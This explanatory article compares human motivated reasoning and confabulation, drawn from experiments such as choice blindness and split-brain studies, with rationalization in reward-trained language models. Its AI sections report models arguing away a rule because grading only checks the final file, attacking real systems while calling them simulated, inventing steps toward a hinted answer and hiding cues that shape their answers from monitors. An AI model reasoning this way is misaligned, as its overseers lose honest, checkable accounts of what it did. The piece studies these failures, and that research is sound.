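# Motivated reasoning and confabulation in people as a guide to rationalization in reward-trained language models

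## What are motivated reasoning, confabulation and rationalization, and what would each be in a language model?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a favored conclusion shapes how the reasoner handles the evidence. Confabulation is giving a false account of one's own choice, or of what caused it, without intending to deceive. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades, and AI researchers now use the same terms for large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check what the models are doing. If training can bias that reasoning toward a particular conclusion, the check is less reliable than it appears.

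In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) asked shoppers to choose between two jams, then to taste the chosen one again and explain why they had picked it. Before the second tasting, the experimenters secretly switched the contents of the containers. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. The rest of the time, they gave reasons for preferring the jam they had turned down.

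The other case involves Qwen-3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave it a multiple-choice science question, and it answered A. They then added markup that labeled B as the correct choice. The model switched to B and argued for it without mentioning the label. In both cases the argument sounds reasonable, but something outside the argument caused the choice.

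### Telling the terms apart

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, define motivated reasoning by its result: people are more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach. They do this by handling evidence in a biased way, an idea most researchers trace to a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. For example, in six studies of job and college admissions decisions, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found that participants inflated the value of their preferred candidates' qualifications, and so managed to appear unbiased even to themselves. The qualifications were real and did affect the decisions, but participants' preferences determined how much weight they gave them.

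Post-hoc rationalization is constructing reasons for a conclusion that something else has already determined. It differs from motivated reasoning in that evidence can no longer change the conclusion. A committee member who favors one applicant, but would drop her on learning that her degree was forged, is engaged in motivated reasoning. A colleague who would find a way around even the forged degree is rationalizing. Real cases fall anywhere between the two, and placing them usually requires knowing what the person would have done with different evidence.

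Confabulation concerns the accounts people give of themselves. The jam shoppers showed choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's recorded choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had first reported it with pairs of faces in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. A confabulated explanation is normally also a post-hoc rationalization, but not every rationalization is a confabulation, because a rationalizer may know what drove the decision.

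To lie, a speaker must believe one thing and say another in order to mislead. A plain error can occur without a favored conclusion or a hidden cause. For example, someone who adds a column of figures badly is as likely to get a total that is too high as too low.

| | What fixed the conclusion? | Did the stated reasons play a part? | Could the speaker know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | The evidence, read with a tilt toward a favored conclusion | Yes, with distorted weights | Possibly, by asking how they would have read the same evidence for the other side |
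| Post-hoc rationalization | A wish, habit, order or cue that came before the reasons | No | Sometimes |
| Confabulation | A cause outside the speaker's view | No, or only by coincidence | Not by introspection, though an outside record could correct them |
| Lying | Whatever the speaker actually believes or wants | No, the speaker picked them for the audience | Yes |
| Plain error | The evidence, misread in no particular direction | Yes | Yes, by checking the work |

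### How a language model comes to write reasons

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Nobody writes the rules that determine which token comes out. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own strategies during training, in a form their developers mostly cannot read.

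A chain of thought is text that the model produces in this same way before its answer or action. It can strongly affect the answer, because the network reads it back when computing that answer. But the mechanism doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the text, or that the text describes the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic acknowledged in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) that there is no specific reason why a chain of thought must accurately reflect the underlying process. Researchers call this accuracy the chain of thought's faithfulness.

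The underlying process consists of activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text, which researchers can record. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained small classifiers, called probes, on activations and could often recover which option a hint had pointed to, even when the chain of thought never mentioned the hint. Information can therefore be present in the network but missing from the text, so researchers can test whether a model "could know" something.

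Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after a model has learned to produce fluent text. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For example, in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) drew 16 attempts for each prompt and trained the model toward the highest-scoring one and away from the lowest. They went through the training set ten times, drawing new attempts each time. In most of their tasks, an attempt scored 1 if it recommended the option they had chosen to reward and 0 if it did not, with a small deduction for bad formatting. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the score. A model can also earn reward in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

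Each of these human terms has a candidate counterpart in a language model. The clearest candidate for confabulation comes from arithmetic. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds two numbers and found parallel pathways, one computing the sum's rough size and another its exact final digit. When they asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method. That account is false, but nothing suggests that Claude aimed to deceive. It plausibly learned to explain addition from human explanations and learned to do addition separately. The same researchers saw something close to post-hoc rationalization when they gave Claude a hard math problem with an incorrect hint. Claude worked backward from the hinted answer and made up intermediate steps to fit.

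It is harder to show that a model lied, because that requires showing what the model believed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic studied Claude Mythos 5, a model that attacked real systems during a security test while writing that they were simulated. The company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, though the model's answers to follow-up questions contradicted each other. Anthropic also withdrew an earlier claim about what the model had believed, because the claim rested solely on what the model had written. It called the behavior "biased reasoning", meaning interpreting evidence selectively in ways that favor justifying the model's actions. Shortly before, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it had used the psychologists' term, motivated reasoning.

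### A definition that does without desires

Howe and Carroll take their definition of motivated reasoning from psychology, where the reasoner has a desired outcome in mind and works toward it by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. "Desired" is an awkward word for a neural network, but we can test for motivated reasoning without it, by holding the evidence fixed and changing only which conclusion the model's training or prompt favors. If the model then searches for, weighs or interprets the evidence differently, in a way that supports the favored conclusion, its reasoning is motivated.

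A language model favors a conclusion, in this sense, when it has a trained or prompted tendency to reach it. Researchers can measure that tendency in outputs over many runs without settling whether anything in the network wants or feels. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) models human thought in a similar way. It treats a person's chain of thought as a pattern that the brain completes step by step, steered by an implicit norm tied to a social identity, which fills the role ordinarily given to "wanting".

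This makes the category broad. If a lawyer tells a model to write the case for the defense, the model is doing motivated reasoning. That is harmless to the lawyer, who knows what she asked for, but it becomes harmful when a reader mistakes the brief for an impartial assessment.

The definition also requires more than a changed verdict. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that shift models' decisions without appearing in their reasoning. In a hiring task, it found that the applicant's gender did so in five of seven models, each time in favor of women. The effects it measured were small, around 3 to 5%. This establishes a hidden cause but leaves open whether the models read the qualifications differently for men and women, as the participants of Norton and colleagues did, or read them identically and then shifted the final decision slightly toward women.

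Prior beliefs raise a more serious difficulty. By Bayes' rule, the odds one should give a claim after seeing evidence are

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who starts at even odds ends at 3 to 1 in favor, and someone who starts at 1 to 9 ends at 1 to 3, still against. They disagree, and neither has done anything wrong. Motivated reasoning would be a distortion of the likelihood ratio itself, or of the choice of what to look at. From outside, the two are difficult to separate, and Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, give this as the reason why disputes over partisan bias in people are so hard to resolve.

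The experiment in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) comes close to the definition but also runs into this difficulty. Four AI agents, models that can write and run code on their own, analyzed 20,000 synthetic health records to decide whether an exposure causes pharyngeal cancer. The data stayed the same, but the exposure was labeled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination, or just "exposure X". Yang had already found that all four models considered alcohol the most likely cause of the three and vaccination the least likely.

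In the data, the exposure had a real harmful effect. Adjusting for patients' characteristics before the exposure recovers that effect. Also adjusting for later medical visits and medication makes the effect look smaller, because these come after the exposure and can carry part of its effect. Claude Opus 4.8 settled on this faulty kind of analysis in 6% of its runs about alcohol and 66% of its runs about vaccination. GLM-5.2 did so in 40% and 72%, respectively.

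The exposures' names could suggest different causal stories, which could justify different adjustments. To test whether this explained the gap, Yang built a second set of data in which the exposure did nothing and the same faulty adjustment created a spurious harm. If so, the gap should have kept its direction. For GLM-5.2 it reversed, and the model chose the faulty analysis 20% of the time for alcohol and 0% for vaccination. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed a smaller reversal. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped choosing the faulty analysis, and GPT-5.6 Sol had not chosen it in either version.

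Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. That seems appropriately cautious, because an honest analyst also has reason to recheck a surprising result more carefully than an expected one, and the names changed the models' beliefs about the exposure as well as whatever conclusion they favored. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports broad agreement among scholars of human politics that a test can succeed only if the experimenter manipulates the directional motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. This is easier to do in models than in people. Howe and Carroll, for instance, trained copies of one model toward opposite choices, rewarding risky recommendations in one run and safe ones in another. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, since reward may still change what a model treats as likely as well as what it favors.

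### Slanted is not the same as unfaithful

Howe and Carroll argue that faithfulness, which is whether a model "says what it thinks", is separate from motivated reasoning, which is whether it "thinks what it wants to think". A chain of thought could therefore mislead without hiding anything, by accurately recording slanted reasoning. It could also be even-handed but have little to do with how the model got its answer.

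| | Even-handed | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | In Yang's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol often applies a fixed analytical rule, whichever way the results point | In training, Claude Mythos 5 writes that force-quitting a program technically breaks the rules, then argues that the grading looks only at the final file |
| **Unfaithful** | Claude adds along parallel pathways and describes the school method | Claude invents steps that lead to a wrong hint and presents them as a derivation |

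In the training example from Anthropic's assessment, the slant is easy to see because the model states the rule and then argues it away. Most slanted reasoning is less obvious. If a trained tendency makes some arguments look stronger than they are, and the chain of thought lists those arguments without mentioning the tendency, it omits one of the causes of the answer. On a strict reading of faithfulness, that makes it unfaithful. Slant and unfaithfulness are fully separate properties only if faithfulness covers the steps of the reasoning and not whatever made those steps attractive.

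The distinction still matters for anyone relying on a monitor, a second model that reads the first one's reasoning and flags problems. Even if developers could make every chain of thought an exact transcript of the reasoning behind the answer, a monitor could still be misled by that reasoning and approve something it should have flagged.

It also affects how to classify the Qwen case. Mirtaheri and Belkin count a response as motivated when the model gives the hinted answer with the hint but a different answer without it, and for their probe tests they screened out responses that openly mentioned the hint. The remaining responses are unfaithful, because the hint influenced them and the model did not report it, but they may not be slanted. A label marking B as correct is evidence for B, though perhaps poor evidence, so a student who trusted it would be using information rather than distorting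 it. A test for slant would need a cue that makes B the favored answer without making it more likely to be true, such as a history of reward for answering B.

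## How do incentives bend human reasoning?

Psychologists and economists have tested how incentives affect reasoning by giving people a reason to prefer one conclusion, then measuring how they read the evidence. The reason is chosen at random so that it is unrelated to the truth. The best of these experiments show that an arbitrary incentive changes what people believe. Some of the most famous studies instead started with people who already disagreed, and their results are harder to interpret.

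### Kunda's theory

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

Experimenters usually create accuracy goals by making mistakes more consequential, for example by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgments to others. Participants then rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, the warning reduced bias when it came before participants saw the information, but had no effect when it came after they saw the information and before they gave their judgment. Wanting to be accurate also does not help people who lack a better method or who mistake a bad method for a good one.

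In Kunda's theory, directional goals work by biasing how people search their memory. People look for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion they want, and don't realize that they would have found different ones if they had a different goal. In one experiment, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them to recall their own past behavior. The first group recalled more memories of introverted behavior. In a second study, participants who had learned to value introversion also retrieved such memories faster.

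People can also search for rules of inference that support the conclusion they want. Ginossar and Trope used a puzzle in which a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. Participants learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cars are, and most ignore the second figure. But when asked to answer as the green car company's lawyer, participants used that figure, and gave a much lower probability that the car was green when green cars were rare. The rule they applied was correct, so motivated reasoning can consist entirely of sound steps and still be biased in which steps the reasoner takes.

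Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, which preserves an "illusion of objectivity". For example, extraverts who learned to value introversion rated themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts. In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment, participants told someone else that a boring task had been very enjoyable. Afterwards they rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.45 for those who had not had to praise it. Their opinion had moved toward what they had said, but was still far less enthusiastic.

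Kunda admitted that the evidence for biased memory search was mostly indirect. She also suggested that a motive may only affect which question people ask themselves. Someone who would like to be extraverted asks "Am I extraverted?" and then, out of ordinary habit, looks for examples that confirm it. Snyder and Cantor had shown this habit in people with no stake in the answer. Their participants read about a person and, days later, judged whether that person suited a job for an extravert or a job for an introvert. They reported more facts that fit whichever type they were asked about. If Kunda's suggestion is right, a slanted question is enough to produce slanted reasoning, even if the reasoner wants nothing while answering it, which makes it easier to see how a language model could reason this way.

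### Experiments that assign the incentive

In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave participants a strip of paper that supposedly tested saliva for an enzyme deficiency. As the psychologist Daniel Gilbert explains in a passage reproduced by the blog Decision Science News, the strip never changed color, and the experimenters varied only what a change would mean. The unchanged strip was bad news for participants who believed a change would show they were healthy, and good news for the others. Those with bad news waited longer before accepting the result. In another of the experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. Participants who liked him kept turning cards in search of something favorable, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

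Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) had 94 participants bargain in pairs, one as the plaintiff and one as the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The plaintiff was asking for $100,000. Both sides read the same case file, privately estimated what the judge would award and what a fair settlement would be, and then negotiated. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others only after giving their estimates.

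According to figures compiled by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) in *Self-Persuasion*, learning the roles first widened the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' estimates by about $26,000 for the fair settlement and $25,500 for the judge's award. Both effects are large, at roughly one standard deviation each. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, the effects were 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations, about half the original size on average.

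The pairs who learned their roles late gave their estimates before they had a side, so their answers show how people judge the file with nothing at stake. The comparison establishes that having a side biases the estimates, but it can't alone show whether the bias enters while people read or only when they judge. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) traces the bias to selective evaluation of information. It also concludes that the bias causes negotiations to fail, and that debiasing the bargainers makes failure less common.

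Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether experienced people with real stakes show the same effect at four international debating competitions. The organizers assign each team at random to argue for or against a motion, with 15 minutes to prepare. The study surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions. After preparing but before debating, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, the statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

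The researchers paid for accuracy. A debater who reported a probability of *r* percent won a cash prize with probability

w = 1 − (R − r/100)²,

where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Under this rule, people have the best chance of winning if they report what they really believe.

The groups on the two sides of the debate had the same factual beliefs before they learned their motion and side. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by 7 percentage points, with each group leaning toward the facts that suited its side. Debaters also became more confident that their side would win in the other rooms, where their own skill could make no difference, and the gap between the groups on this measure was 6 points. A third measure, how they divided money between charities, showed no clear effect before the debate.

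Hearing the other side for an hour did little to close these gaps. Debaters could list more opposing arguments afterwards, 3.5 on average, up from 2.8, but the gap in factual beliefs only narrowed to about 5 points, and most of it remained the next day. The effects on the three measures average about a fifth of the size found in earlier laboratory studies. The researchers think this difference may reflect the polarizing topics used in the laboratory or a tendency for journals to publish large effects.

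Schwardmann and colleagues also raised the prize from 5 to 50 euros for some questions and found no clear reduction in bias. This is weaker evidence that larger incentives don't help than it seems. The estimate for factual beliefs is imprecise and compatible with a reduction of about 5 points, which would be most of the gap. The payment rule also barely penalizes small misreports. A report 10 points away from the debater's real belief lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point, which is worth 50 cents even with the larger prize.

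Asking people to change their reasoning in a specific way may reduce bias more than asking them to be accurate in general. Kunda describes a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which participants judged research on capital punishment. Telling them to be objective and unbiased did not reduce their bias, but asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite eliminated it.

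### Could prior beliefs explain the results?

Critics raised the problem of prior beliefs in the 1970s, before Kunda's review, against studies of self-serving conclusions. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand make a modern version of this objection to studies of political bias. In a common design, researchers show everyone the same study but vary its conclusion at random, so that it suits one party or the other. They then check whether people judge the study more favorably when it suits their own party. But a conclusion that suits someone's party usually also fits what that person already believed. Randomizing the conclusion changes both at once, so researchers can't tell which one affected the person's judgment.

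People's prior beliefs should affect how good they think a study is, as well as how likely they think its conclusion is. For example, Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that a drug works, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Neither cares whether it works. They read a study that reports that it does. Before seeing the result, both think the study is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss.

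For Ana, the probability that a sound study would report success is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

and for Ben it is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Ana and Ben both think a flawed study would report success with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, Ana should now think the study is sound with probability 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), and Ben with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5).

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
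| Chance the drug works, before reading | 90% | 10% |
| Chance the study is sound, before seeing the result | 50% | 50% |
| Chance the study is sound, after seeing the result | 62% | 26% |
| Chance the drug works, after reading | 95% | 21% |

Ben now thinks much less of the study than Ana does, and if the result had been the opposite, they would have swapped opinions about its quality. Someone who saw only these ratings might conclude that both were biased, although both followed the rules of probability exactly. A better clue is in the last row, where both became more confident that the drug works and their odds rose by the same factor.

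A 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, as Kunda summarizes it, showed both patterns. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found more fault with the study that contradicted them, as Ana and Ben would have. After reading a single study, and before seeing the experimenters' criticisms of it, participants on both sides moved toward its conclusion, as in the example. But after reading two opposing studies along with criticisms of each, the two sides ended up further apart. The simple model doesn't predict that, because two such studies with opposite results should cancel out. But more complicated models without any motive can produce it, so the experiment doesn't settle whether motives were involved.

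One way to meet the objection is to compare people who share prior beliefs but have different stakes. Kunda had participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risks as serious. This makes prior beliefs a less likely explanation, provided that men and women began with similar beliefs about caffeine, as they presumably did.

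Experiments that assign the stake at random are more convincing, provided that the assignment gives people no information about the truth. The lawsuit and debating experiments meet this condition, because being made the plaintiff or having to argue for a motion is no evidence about the merits of the case. Random assignment also makes the groups' prior beliefs similar on average, and the debating surveys confirmed this directly.

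In their saliva test experiment, Ditto and Lopez chose at random who got bad news about their health. But most people who feel well have good reason to expect that they are healthy, so the bad news was surprising as well as unwelcome, and it makes sense to check a surprising result more carefully. The experiment shows that people scrutinize bad news more closely, but not how much of that scrutiny comes from not wanting it to be true.

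Random assignment does not show how the incentive works. The debaters had spent 15 minutes preparing one side, and Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the debaters' failure to allow for this one-sided preparation. That resembles Kunda's biased search, but it doesn't show that the debaters would have given the same argument more weight when it helped them.

*Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* tests more directly whether people give more weight to favorable evidence. The experimenters paid participants to judge accurately which of two situations they were in, one more desirable than the other. They then modeled each judgment as a running total of evidence that starts at some point, moves at some rate, and produces a decision when it reaches a threshold. In the fitted model, the total started closer to the desirable answer, which acts like a prior belief in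 that answer, and moved toward it faster, which means that favorable evidence counted for more.

### Are better reasoners more biased?

If motivated reasoning depends on building a good case, people who are better at building one might be more prone to it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this with a problem that has a tempting wrong answer. Suppose 220 of 300 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 100 of 120 who did not use it. More users than non-users improved, but only 73% of users did, compared with 83% of non-users, so the cream appears to do harm. People who were good with numbers solved such problems more often than others.

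The researchers then presented the same figures as data on whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. Participants' answers now split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues proposed that people accept the tempting answer when it suits their politics and examine the figures more closely when it doesn't, but that only numerate people then find the right answer.

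This became one of the best-known findings in the field, but later studies have mostly failed to reproduce it. Ballarini and Sloman reported early on that they could not replicate the effect, though Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their experiment was a convincing replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a version about immigration policy. They report reproducing the motivated numeracy effect, but found no sign that highly numerate participants were more polarized, which was the most striking part of the original result.

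Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find the motivated numeracy effect in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. They fixed their methods and analysis in advance, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the result they hoped for. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper on how to interpret Kahan's results, lists this study among four that failed to find the effect. It adds a fifth, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro and colleagues, 2023), which was designed with criticisms of earlier replications in mind and used a large sample chosen to represent the US population.

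Even the basic political bias can be small in tasks like these. In the first study of *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, participants' attitudes to climate regulation correlated only 0.09 with the direction of their errors, so attitudes accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The researchers reworded the materials for their second study to try to strengthen the effect.

In the debating experiments, debaters with above-average experience showed less than half as much bias in their factual beliefs as the others, though they were just as overconfident about their side's chances. This also counts against the idea that skill makes people more biased, so the human evidence gives little reason to expect that a language model will rationalize more simply because it reasons better.

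## Why do people give reasons for choices they did not make?

Incentives can bias how people reach a conclusion, but people can also be wrong about how they reached one even when they have nothing obvious to gain from the mistake. Some of the clearest examples come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the main bundle of fibers between the brain's two hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy. The left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand. After the operation, an experimenter can show a picture to one hemisphere without the information reaching the other.

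*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga in which a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. The patient then pointed to matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When the experimenter asked why, the answer had to come from the left hemisphere, which had no information about the snow. The patient replied that the chicken went with the claw, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In another experiment, researchers showed the command "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. According to *A little history goes a long way*, he explained why he stood up by saying, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

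The researchers knew what had caused these actions and that the speaking hemisphere had no access to the cause. The explanations were false, but nothing suggests that the patients were lying. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations "the interpreter". The surgery had physically cut off the information, so these experiments can't show how often people with intact brains do the same thing.

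### Nisbett and Wilson's challenge

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people with intact brains routinely give wrong explanations for their choices. In one study, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

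In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide.

People also reported influences that did not exist. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact.

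Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. They base these judgments on ideas that they mostly share with those around them. Fabric quality is a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings, unlike the pair's position on the table. On this theory, people's explanations are often correct, but only because the real cause happens to be plausible.

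The theory predicts that outsiders who know only the general situation will give the same explanations and be right just as often. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a counseling job. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants made four judgments about her and rated how much each fact had influenced each judgment. Observers, who never saw the file, estimated how such facts would influence their own judgments.

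| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with the facts' actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows which facts ought to count. Observers were just as accurate there, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

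These correlations are less conclusive than they look, because each compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact. The averages also don't show whether the people most influenced by a fact reported the most influence. In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that several of the studies had used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalyzed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report.

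Another critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argues that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson had admitted something similar about the stocking study, where people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also admitted that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more than the factor under study. In the detergent study, for example, half of those who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it without the word pairs, and some of them may have given it because their mother used that detergent.

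In the 1980s, the psychologist Peter White raised a deeper problem with the comparison with observers. A person who remembers making a choice and an observer who guesses at the reason for it can reach the same explanation in different ways, so their agreement does not show that both were guessing. Johansson, Hall and colleagues concluded in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006) that this research had stalled partly because nobody had a set of explanations known to be false to compare with ordinary ones. Their method, choice blindness, was meant to provide that set.

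### The face experiment

In the original 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick in which he held up two cards, each hiding a second card that showed the other face. After the participant pointed to one, he laid the cards face down and slid the hidden one across the table, covering the chosen card with his sleeve. The participant picked up a photograph of the face they had just rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

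The researchers counted a swap as detected immediately if the participant gave any sign that something was wrong. By that standard, participants caught 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly specific questions, then described the trick. Participants who said they had noticed something could then pick out the photographs they thought had been swapped. Even when the researchers included people who also picked photographs that had not been swapped, the total detection rate was no more than 26%.

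Participants did not detect more swaps when the two faces were very different than when they were similar. Those with unlimited time to choose did somewhat better, but even with dissimilar faces, they immediately caught no more than 27% of swaps. When the researchers described the experiment as a hypothetical to participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

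The explanations for swapped and unswapped faces were very similar. They were about equally long, and independent raters who did not know which were which found them equally detailed, emotional and confident. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but did so in only 5% of those explanations. Some reasons given after a swap applied only to the face in the participant's hand, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. Others applied only to the original choice, as when a participant holding a photo of an unsmiling woman said that she had smiled. Many were too general to assign to either face.

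In the 2006 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues analyzed 391 explanations from a new experiment, looking at features such as hedges, pauses, word types and pronouns. In longer explanations, people used slightly more nouns and slightly more positive adjectives when explaining their real choices than when explaining choices they had not made. These were the only two statistically significant differences among the 47 comparisons the researchers tabulated, and chance alone would produce about two. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations. The researchers also found no difference in how often people said "I" or "me", which liars had done less than truth-tellers in an earlier study.

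So the wording of an explanation may reveal very little about whether it is true. Johansson and colleagues went further and raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful explanation is what needs to be argued for. The similarity doesn't establish that, because people might always explain their choice by looking at the photograph and describing what they like about it. This would give the wrong answer after a swap, but without one it would often identify the features that attracted them, even though they never consulted a memory of choosing.

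### From faces to jam and moral opinions

Unfamiliar faces are easy to forget, so researchers have tested other kinds of choice. *Magic on the Menu* describes how the experimenters in the jam study, which also included teas, switched the products by turning over double-ended jars. Participants who missed a switch were no less confident in their choice than those who had tasted the product they really chose. Other researchers have found choice blindness with voices and with people's reports of their own symptoms. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, one of these studies, reports that forgetting alone is not enough to cause the effect.

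*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) applied the method to opinions that people might be expected to know well. The researchers asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The statements to be altered were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings on the page didn't change, so someone who had agreed that an action was forbidden could now appear to have agreed that it was permitted.

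The researchers then asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three had been reversed. Participants noticed 41% of the reversals immediately, usually assuming that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were somewhat better at noticing reversals of strong opinions, but even when they had chosen 1 or 9, they missed 31% of them.

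Participants also defended the false answer more strongly when it was more extreme. Raters who saw only transcripts estimated each speaker's position, and for accepted reversals their estimates correlated 0.71 with the altered rating. People seem to have treated the mark on the page as information about what they believed. That isn't unreasonable, since they had made the mark themselves moments earlier and had no reason to suspect a trick.

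### Did people really fail to notice?

Choice blindness experiments mostly rely on participants to report swaps, and someone who notices a swap may have reasons not to mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this possibility with a computer version in which 41 people chose between color photographs. In eight of 30 trials, the computer showed them the photograph they had not chosen, as if it were their choice. Participants mentioned 56% of these swaps when explaining their choices. Later, after learning about the swaps, they looked at a sheet showing all the pairs and tried to pick out the swapped ones. They identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped.

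Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the task. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for whatever photograph they saw. If they remembered this correctly, they knew they had not chosen the photograph and were playing along, not confabulating. Pupils typically widen in response to surprise, and participants' pupils widened about as much after swaps they did not mention as after swaps they did.

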